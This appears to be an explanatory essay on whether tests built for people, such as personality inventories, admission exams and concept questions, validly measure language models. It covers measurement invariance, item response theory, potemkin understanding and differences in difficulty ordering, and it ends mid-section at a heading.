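# Can tests calibrated on people measure the abilities and preferences of AI systems?

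## What does it take for a human test to measure an AI system?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring qualities of people that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability, extraversion or depression. Its instruments include admission exams, intelligence tests, personality inventories and surveys of values. Psychologists and exam boards wrote these tests for people and checked them on people, but researchers have been trying them on machines for decades. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back to a 1964 program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. The practice became routine with large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the GRE and the American law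 school admission test with the scores of human candidates.

The meaning of a person's test score depends on how people differ from one another. Someone who does well on number puzzles will probably do well on word puzzles, and psychologists can rely on this because many people have taken both. Anwar and colleagues (2024) doubt that the same holds for language models. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, they write that models' capabilities may have a different "shape" from human ones, even where a model and a group of people reach the same accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing systems). For example, GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, whereas a person who can count to 100 can also count to 83. On the other hand, Google's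 Gemini 1.5 could translate English sentences into Kalamang, a language new to it, after receiving teaching material in its prompt, where a person might need weeks of study.

Both models are long out of date, and their successors do far better. But the remark is about the pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which can stay strange even as performance improves. The question is whether AI systems differ from one another, and fail, in ways similar enough to humans for scores on a human test to mean the same thing.

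### How psychologists make a test

A test starts with a construct, or latent trait, which is the unobserved quality that the test-maker wants to measure. Defining one requires evidence. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues recount in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026). Their running example is the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults. Its constructs are open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and its items are 60 short self-descriptions that people rate on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

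The test-makers then write the items. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) advises drafting at least twice as many as the finished test will hold, since many will fail. The test-makers try the drafts on five to fifteen people who think aloud while answering, which shows which questions people misread. Then they give the items to a larger sample. A common rule of thumb is ten people per item, or 200 to 300 people in all. They drop items that nearly everyone gets right or that have little to do with the rest. They use the answers to the remaining items to estimate how many traits are at work and how strongly each item reflects them, and they check that structure on new data. They should test reliability and validity before using the scores to tell someone that she is more extraverted than most people.

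Factor analysis is the usual tool for working out how many traits lie behind a set of answers. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, one unobserved trait could account for both answers. The analyst looks for a small number of such traits, called factors, that reproduce the correlations between answers reasonably well, and estimates how strongly each item reflects each factor, which is called its factor loading. The result depends on who is in the sample. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, analysed 12 cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. Three factors described the results clearly when he treated the women and men as two groups. When he pooled them, he needed a fourth factor, which made no sense without knowing that it reflected differences between the sexes. Pooling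 people and language models in one sample risks producing a similar factor that reflects differences between the two groups.

Item response theory works at the level of the single question. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. With a = 1 and ability one unit above difficulty, it is 73%. The analyst estimates everybody's ability and every item's difficulty together, from the same table of right and wrong answers, and can then compare people who answered different questions, provided the sets of questions are linked. The formula has no term for what kind of test-taker θ belongs to. If an item is harder for one group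 than for another at the same ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning, a single b cannot serve both.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which scores stay the same over replications of the measurement. For a person, a replication might be a second sitting or a reworded form. As Lin explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a test's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate with an outcome at 0.63 at most. The Big Five Inventory-2 has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks.

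Validity is harder to define. The American Educational Research Association and two other bodies publish a rulebook called *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The chapter *Validity* in its 2014 edition treats validity as a matter of evidence for a particular interpretation of a score, and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A mathematics test may be good evidence of which course a pupil should take next but poor evidence of how well the teacher teaches. Sühr and colleagues prefer a stricter definition by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and others, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. A test can be highly reliable without being valid in either sense. Lin gives the example of a fever thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time.

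### Equal scores, different meanings

Psychometricians often write the link between a trait and an answer as a straight line:

X = α + λ × trait + noise

X is the answer to one item, α is the baseline, and λ is the factor loading. If λ is large, people with more of the trait give noticeably higher answers, and if λ is zero, the answer doesn't depend on the trait.

A test-maker who wants to compare two groups needs this link to be the same in both, a condition called measurement invariance. Meredith, who credits the definition to Mellenbergh, states it as

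F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x is a set of answers, w the level of the trait, v the group and F the distribution of answers. Once the trait level is known, in other words, knowing the group adds nothing to a prediction of the answers. Meredith's concern was fairness in hiring and university admissions: two applicants with the same ability should have the same chances of any given score. In the straight-line equation, invariance means that both groups share the same α, the same λ and the same noise.

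Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person answers an extraversion item with α = 1 and λ = 0.8, and a language model answers it with α = 3.4 and λ = 0. Leaving out the noise, their answers on a five-point scale are:

| Trait level | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

At trait level 3, the person and the model both score 3.4. A psychologist can infer the person's trait level from that score, but nobody can infer the model's, because the model would have scored 3.4 at any trait level, or without the trait.

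Personality questionnaires contain items worded in opposite directions, so a model that picks the same option every time scores near the middle of the scale. Average human scores can also lie close to the middle, and in one sample they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. Sühr and colleagues therefore give little weight to findings that a model's average personality is "human-like", because a study of that kind could hardly have produced evidence against the trait. Favouring one option whatever the question is a form of response bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, conclude from 56 models that the profiles come mostly from the questionnaires themselves.

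Full invariance is hard to achieve, and psychometricians also work with weaker versions. Metric invariance requires only equal loadings. If it holds, a one-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in the trait as a one-point gap between two people, but a model and a person with equal scores could still have different levels of the trait. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, examined mood ratings from Minnesota and China and discussed partial invariance, where only some of the items behave alike in both groups. Some researchers think even this literature demands too much. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the political scientist Christian Welzel, who rejects strict invariance as a requirement. It also cites an analysis showing that Welzel's own index of emancipative values fails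 strict invariance across countries, with only one of its components meeting it. This is a reasonable argument against insisting on perfect invariance, but it doesn't justify skipping the check. If a survey already loses some of its meaning between countries, there is less reason to assume that it keeps its meaning for a language model, which differs from people much more than people in different countries differ from each other.

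### Where the chain breaks for language models

Sühr and colleagues identify two problems, one of which they call population mismatch. The loadings of the Big Five Inventory-2 were estimated from the answers of English-speaking adults. A language model is outside that population, just as a seven-year-old is outside the population the SAT was built for. The test will still return a profile for the model, but researchers can at least check whether the profile means anything by collecting answers from models and estimating the loadings again.

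They did this by running the questionnaire 100 times on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. One of the open-mindedness items is a statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (the square of the loading). In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6%, and none of the item's loadings on the other four traits reached the usual threshold of 0.3 either.

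Construct mismatch is the other way a human test can fail on an AI system, and new data alone will not fix it. The Big Five summarise how people behave, which depends a lot on having a body and living among other people. If a model's behaviour has different regularities, the traits worth naming are probably different too. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Lin makes the same point about a model that endorses a statement about worrying over the future. In people, anxiety presupposes a lasting self that bad things can happen to, and no one has established that current models have one.

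None of this proves that language models have no personality, and Sühr and colleagues say that such a proof is impossible. Researchers can find out whether the theory behind the test explains the models' answers as well as it explains people's. Scores can also be hard to interpret when researchers compare models only with each other. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's average by training it further on law. It would be absurd to report this as a gain in general intelligence.

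### Exams and questionnaires

The risk differs between kinds of test. Ye and colleagues separate cognitive tests, which score speed or accuracy, from personality tests, which record what someone typically does or prefers. Exam questions have right answers, so a high mark shows that the model solved those problems. However, it may have met them in its training data, and it may produce potemkins, which are errors on a concept after correct answers that would prove understanding in a person. There is no correct degree of agreement with a questionnaire item such as "I am talkative", so if the model's responses aren't linked to the trait, they show only which options it picked.

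Ye and colleagues use "construct" only for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, with no claim about inner states. This avoids the argument over whether a machine can feel anxious, but the statistical requirements remain. To justify calling a behavioural pattern extraversion, researchers still have to show that it appears consistently across items and predicts some behaviour outside the questionnaire.

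### Who is the test-taker?

In a human study, 300 answer sheets represent 300 people. It is much less clear what counts as one respondent when testing language models, and Sühr and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

Many researchers count each model as one member of the population being tested. Jung, Lutz and colleagues do so in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) because this is the usual practice. Hugging Face's public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a few common ancestors, so the number of independent cases is far smaller.

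Other studies count personas, meaning the many characters one model plays. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) used a panel of 2,058 real people. The researchers copied one person's answers to one questionnaire word for word into the prompt and had the model fill in a different questionnaire as that person. They did this with 40 people for each pair of questionnaires. The spread in the results therefore comes partly from differences among the people on the panel and partly from how the model interprets each person's answers.

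The easiest way to get a sample is to run the same model repeatedly and count each run as a participant. Lin warns that treating 1,000 runs as 1,000 participants makes the results look far more certain than they are. The spread between runs also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next word, so the answers barely vary and there are no correlations to analyse. Even at temperature 1.0, GPT-4 answered each of 18 of the 60 items the same way in all 100 runs, and Sühr and colleagues had to leave those items out.

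This affects how much weight their 0.25 deserves. They compared 470 different people with 100 runs of one model, which is closer to asking one person the same questions a hundred times. One person's hundred answer sheets might not reproduce the Big Five. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), varied the answers by assigning personas and also found loadings substantially different from the human ones, so the result does not depend on repeated runs alone. Neither design shows how the items would behave across a large and varied set of models, which would be the closest comparison to a human sample.

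### The test as a plain task

A simpler way to use a human test is to make no claim about traits. If a model gets 90% of the questions on a tax exam right, it can answer that sort of tax question, and that is useful for someone with tax questions to know. The testing profession allows for this use. According to the *Validity* chapter, some constructs concern only whether the test-taker solved the problem, not how. Lin likewise writes that accuracy and reliability may be enough when a model serves as a tool, for example to sort texts into categories.

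Sühr and colleagues cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who credits benchmarks with much of machine learning's progress because they let anyone try any method and see whether it wins. Benchmark rankings can also be stable. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this but still want benchmarks treated as tasks and not described as measurements. They note that the order is stable only among models that learned from the same data. People and language models learned from different data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on the next.

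The plain reading is safe as long as the user applies it only to the questions on the test, but people rarely do that. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam. The exam has never needed to test whether candidates invent court cases, because people who know the law well enough to pass seldom do. A federal judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up, though nothing suggests that the lawyers had the exam result in mind.

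## When does passing a human exam show that a model understands the subject?

Someone who passes a well-made exam can usually do more than answer the questions in it. A lecturer asks a few questions about Nash equilibrium (a state of a game in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) and assumes that a student who gets them right could also find the equilibrium in another game. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption is reasonable for people and what would have to be true for it to hold for language models.

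Machine learning researchers used to conclude less from a good test result. When a program classified X-rays well, they expected only that it would do well on more X-rays of the same sort, and nobody said it understood vision. When a language model does well on an Advanced Placement exam, people are more willing to conclude that it understands the subject, because they trust that exam to reveal understanding in teenagers.

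### Why a few questions are enough for people

The argument concerns concepts, meaning rules that sort things into instances and non-instances. "Haiku" is a concept. Lincoln's birth in 1809 is only a fact, since no general rule follows from it. Let X be all the strings of text that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

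f : X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every string it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, F_l is the set that language models can hold, and anything in either set other than f* is a misunderstanding.

No examiner can check a student against f* on every string in X. In practice this doesn't matter, because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. A student who thinks that haiku have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one poem is enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set S as a minimal set of strings such that

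if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets all of S right, in other words, cannot be holding any of the human misunderstandings.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one (5-7-5 syllables), an incorrect one (5-8-5), and a loose one that accepts any three short lines. An examiner shows them a poem and asks whether it is a haiku.

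| Syllables in the poem | Correct answer | 5-8-5 believer | Accepts any three short lines | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4-6-4 | no | no | yes | no |
| 5-7-6 | no | no | yes | yes |

The 5-7-5 and 4-6-4 poems make a keystone set. The 5-8-5 believer gets one of them wrong and the loose reader gets the other wrong, so a person who gets both right must have the correct interpretation. The model in the last column also gets both right, but accepts a poem with one syllable too many. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

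A human exam tests a model's understanding if the interpretations a model could hold are the same as those a person could hold (F_l = F_h). Potemkins cannot occur in that case, because f*, the correct interpretation, is the only one a person could hold that answers all of S correctly. A model that answers all of S correctly must therefore hold f* too.

The condition is stricter than it needs to be. It would be enough for F_l to lie inside F_h, or for every misunderstanding found only in models to lead to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The paper's abstract says that human benchmarks are valid for models "only" if models misunderstand as people do, but the proof doesn't show this. Still, nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand haiku. Without one, the main reason an examiner could have for trusting the exam is that models' misunderstandings resemble people's.

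An exam score is still informative if models misunderstand a subject in different ways from people. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. But potemkins, cases where a model answers such questions correctly without understanding the concept, weaken the inference from its score to everything else that a person with the same mark could do.

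### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones to look for potemkins. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined by classifying examples as instances or non-instances, generating new examples under constraints, and editing examples to turn them into instances or non-instances. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line of an ABAB poem rhymes with the third. But when it had to complete a poem in that pattern, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out", although it seemed to recognise when asked that the two words do not rhyme.

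The potemkin rate is the proportion of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gives the right answer half the time on classification, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task to make a score of 1 equivalent to chance. They did not rescale the error rates for the other two tasks.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
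| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

In the conference proceedings Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 for classification, but the rates for the seven models in the same table average 0.55.

The rates behind the averages vary widely by model and subject. When asked to generate examples in game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time, while Claude 3.5 had a failure rate of 0.22. Claude 3.5 made no errors when generating examples of psychological biases. These figures are rough because each comes from at most 11 answers.

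Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to build a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An economist could understand Pareto optimality and still get the table wrong. For the biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists. The models disagreed with the majority 31% to 41% of the time. By that standard, a psychologist who disagreed with the other two would also have failed to apply the concept.

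### Models that reject their own answers

A model could get haiku wrong because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, or because it follows no single rule. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that wrote it and asked whether it was an instance. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so that 0 means no contradictions and 1 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.22, and individual models ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which contradicted itself on about a third of its examples.

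This result doesn't fit easily into the framework, where an interpretation always classifies a given string the same way. A model that writes a poem as an example of slant rhyme and then denies that it is one has no single f to compare with f*. It may be better to say that such a model has several interpretations and that the prompt determines which one it uses.

Mancoridis and colleagues used the same idea to look for potemkins without human graders. They chose a question from the knowledge benchmark MMLU that a model had answered correctly, then had the model write and answer five more on the same concept. The model then graded its answers, along with versions to which it had deliberately added a subtle error, because a model that approved every answer would otherwise get a perfect score. They counted every unexpected verdict as evidence of a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, again doubled,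 so about 31% of verdicts were unexpected.

In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and gave the answer as third cousins. The answer is correct, but Claude did not agree with it when grading. The researchers argue that a rejection always reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading, while the procedure misses every wrong answer that the grader accepts. They therefore call the rate a lower bound. It is a fair lower bound on mistakes, but less clearly one on misunderstood concepts, because an arithmetic mistake or a vague question can also produce a disagreement.

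The two measures also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were the most incoherent in the first test but had two of the three lowest potemkin rates in the second. o3-mini showed almost no incoherence but had a high potemkin rate of 0.66. If both procedures measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should agree more closely.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested self-agreement much more extensively, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On its scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reverse of the 2025 scale. When a model had to produce a valid example of a concept and then recognise it, agreement averaged 0.89, compared with 0.67 for invalid examples. In another test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question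 so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered its own question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-4o, the most incoherent model in the 2025 study, came close to perfect agreement on several of the tests with examples and attributes, so the score seems to depend heavily on which concepts and prompts the researchers choose.

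Self-agreement was also a poor sign of competence. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models more often repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed, even after an adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. This pattern appeared between models but not within them, so it rests on a comparison of only a few models. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a tendency to say yes may also have inflated agreement. Still, a model can make the same mistake when it writes an answer and when it checks it, and no test of self-agreement will catch that.

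### Is a definition a fair keystone?

The 2025 experiment depends on the claim that a person who can define a concept can use it. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems all the time and pass exams without understanding much. It adds that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a particular keystone set is sufficient.

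Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we have seen her apply it a few times. In the proceedings version of the haiku example, they credit a person with understanding the concept after a correct definition "and a few examples". That is more than they required of the models before counting errors.

They did try a stricter keystone in a simulation, requiring a correct definition plus several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. Longer keystone sets helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would meet it about 35% of the time.

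In *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, people who practised definitions did better than a control group on questions about those definitions, including questions set in new scenarios, but no better on questions about how the concepts relate to one another. Learning a definition therefore seems to help people recognise new cases, which supports using definitions as keystones for classification. The result gives less support for using them as keystones for a task such as constructing a game, where a person has to combine the concept with several others.

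Recognising a correct definition doesn't reliably show that a model understands the term. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 subtly falsified definitions that every model in the study accepted. One defined a conversational system without saying that the conversation is between the user and the system. Models with extensive background knowledge may fill in the missing part without flagging it. The researchers suspect that people would miss such errors too.

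The most serious gap is the lack of a human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues support their view that people wouldn't make these mistakes with an appendix of examples, but they chose those examples because people typically wouldn't make them. The LessWrong critic guesses, probably correctly, that the human rate is lower than 20% to 30%. (The post halves all the potemkin rates, but only the classification rates in that table had been doubled, so its figures for generating and editing are half what they should be.) Researchers could run a proper comparison cheaply by asking a few hundred students to define the 32 concepts and giving the same tasks to those who succeed. Reid and Vempala did something similar for algorithms. They proposed a hierarchy of levels of understanding, checked it on undergraduate and graduate students, and then applied it to several generations of GPT, finding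 both similarities and differences.

### Newer models

The seven models in the definition experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors are far more capable. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun on this year's models. Several 2026 studies report related gaps between knowing something and applying it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems set in a world with a changed physical law. Models that failed typically stated correctly that a quantity decays exponentially each second, then calculated the result with a relation from ordinary physics. This looks like a potemkin, where a model can state a concept but not apply it, though people who learn a new rule also slip back into the old one.

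Other gaps depend on the model and the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character believes with applied questions about how the character will act and whether the action makes sense. On one benchmark, a Llama model got 99.4% of the belief questions right but only 27.5% of the applied ones. On another, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. The researchers also closed part of the gap by intervening, which suggests that the models had some of the ability but weren't using it.

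*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, keeps the required knowledge the same but varies how much a model must apply it. When questions required more application, none of the eight models improved, and seven did worse across the full set of questions. Even when the prompt supplied the relevant knowledge, accuracy on the most demanding questions ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. People would probably find those questions harder too.

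Variants of a single question provide more direct evidence against relying on short exams. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that 18 models solved a question's whole family of variants less often than they solved the question itself, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The researchers wrote the original questions to make models fail, and solving every variant is harder than solving one question, so some drop was inevitable. But for a model with a drop near the top of that range, one correct answer is very weak evidence that it can solve the next version of the same question.

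### Do models misunderstand as people do?

Comparing models' wrong answers with people's is more direct than looking for potemkins, because the framework depends on whether the ways models misunderstand a concept (F_l) resemble the ways people do (F_h). In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about half the time, and up to 59% of the time for larger models. If models chose randomly among three wrong options, they would pick that answer a third of the time.

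Whether 59% is human-like depends on how often students who answer wrongly choose the most popular wrong option. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of those who answer wrongly choose the most popular one. By that measure, the models look quite human. But the probabilities they gave the wrong options correlated only moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

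The results were different for newer models on a physics test that they could not have seen in training. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave 21 unpublished questions on relative motion to GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, 30 times each, and compared their scores with those of 267 first-year physics students in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

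All three models averaged higher than the students on relative motion, but a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times on a question about a drone crossing a river, which about 84% of students got right. It had misread the diagram and then applied the correct physics to that misreading. On each of the five questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time, its most common wrong answer differed from the students'. Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from misread images and don't reproduce the students' usual difficulties.

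They also found that each model's errors concentrated on one option, while the students' errors were more spread out. This is weaker evidence, because 30 runs of one model are likely to agree with each other more than 267 different people do. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in written mathematics, where model errors formed tight clusters and human errors varied more. This seems to conflict with the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues, which requires human misunderstandings to be few and structured, but the comparison used numerical representations of the text of each error. Students can express the same misconception in many ways, so some of the variety may be in their wording.

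People's and models' errors are more alike on grid puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorts these errors into seven cognitive categories and finds similar profiles for people and models. The categories are broad, so mistakes in the same category can still be quite different.

Models and people share some misunderstandings but not all, and the mismatch can be severe on particular questions. Short exams could still work for AI systems, because they require misunderstandings to be few and known, but not necessarily human. If model errors do cluster, researchers could write keystone questions aimed at models. But the clusters may not last. When Tufino and colleagues turned on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode, its accuracy on a question about a falling pendulum rose from 60% to 100%, while its accuracy on the drone question stayed near zero. Google released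 the version of Gemini 3 Pro that they tested and retired it less than four months later.

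## Are the questions that people find hard also hard for AI systems?

Examiners also rely on the order of difficulty to infer how pupils would do on questions they weren't asked. For example, a pupil who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly solve 3x = 12.

Item response theory predicts how a test-taker will do on some questions from their answers to others, using difficulty values that test-makers estimate from people's answers. Suppose a student's answers to hard questions put her ability at 2. With discrimination set to 1, she has a 95% chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of −1. A model with the same results on the hard questions would get the same ability estimate. But if the easy question has a difficulty of 3 for models, the model's real chance is 27%, and we couldn't tell this from its answers to the hard questions. Extrapolating from one difficulty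 level to another only works if questions have the same order of difficulty for people and models.

### School grades and model errors

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for models. They used right and wrong answers from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark, to fit the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which questions differ only in difficulty. They then compared the resulting ranking of questions with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer.

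They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests discussed below, every sign correlated weakly but positively with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, most correlations were absent or negative. The results elsewhere depended heavily on the sign:

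| Benchmark | Sign of difficulty for people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of ARC questions for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river was in the easiest tenth.

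These labels are a poor substitute for people's answers, though, because they only record when people study a topic. A postgraduate question about "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering" was among the easiest for models, but many people who never studied the topic could guess the answer, since the option about short, intense plasma pulses nearly follows from the name. The MATH questions also all came from the highest of five difficulty levels, so difficulty varied less and any correlation would be harder to detect.

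Kordi and colleagues also sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten levels by how hard they are for models, trained seven small models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved most on levels close in difficulty to the one they were trained on, and less on levels further away. A model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro improved on questions of similar difficulty but did badly on those of medium difficulty and above. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at the easy ones. They conclude that we should not assume a model that does well on hard problems also does well on easy ones.

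That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows what models learn from a set of questions, not what a score predicts. The accuracy of newer Qwen3 models fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, even though their answers weren't used to estimate the difficulties. So models do seem to share an order of difficulty, though not the order of the school curriculum, and a tester could use it to extrapolate.

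### People's actual answers

Exam boards field-test questions on real candidates, which gives a much better measure of how hard the questions are for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared field-test results for four exams with difficulties estimated from the answers of 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question.

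| Exam | Rank correlation | Hard for people, easy for models | Easy for people, hard for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The third column covers the third of questions that people found hardest and shows the proportion of them that over 90% of the models solved. The last column covers the third that people found easiest and shows the proportion of them that fewer than half of the models solved.

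The correlations are low, but the last column shows that hardly any question on these four tests was easy for people and hard for most models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a human exam. However, the SAT sets left out questions that depend on a figure, and misread diagrams caused most of the errors that Tufino and colleagues found in physics.

The medical correlation is also hard to interpret, because at least 90% of the models solved three-quarters of the questions. Suppose that people and models agreed perfectly on difficulty, but the models were much stronger:

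| Item difficulty | Student with ability 0 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% wrong | 0.7% wrong |
| 0 | 50% wrong | 5% wrong |
| 2 | 88% wrong | 27% wrong |

Among 21 such models, the first item would produce about 0.1 wrong answers on average and the second about one, so a single chance error could reverse their order. The correlation of 0.13 therefore mostly shows that the medical exam has become too easy for models' errors to reveal which questions are harder for them. Easiness can't be the whole explanation, because the Cambridge questions were the least easy of the four sets for models and the correlation there was still only 0.31.

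*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) correlated the probability that each of 18 open models gave to the right option with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were highest for intermediate-level English reading, at 0.32 to 0.56. On some fourth-grade American history questions, certain models were more confident on the questions students found harder. These are best-case figures, because the researchers had adjusted the models' confidence to fit the same students' answers.

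### The right order with too little spread

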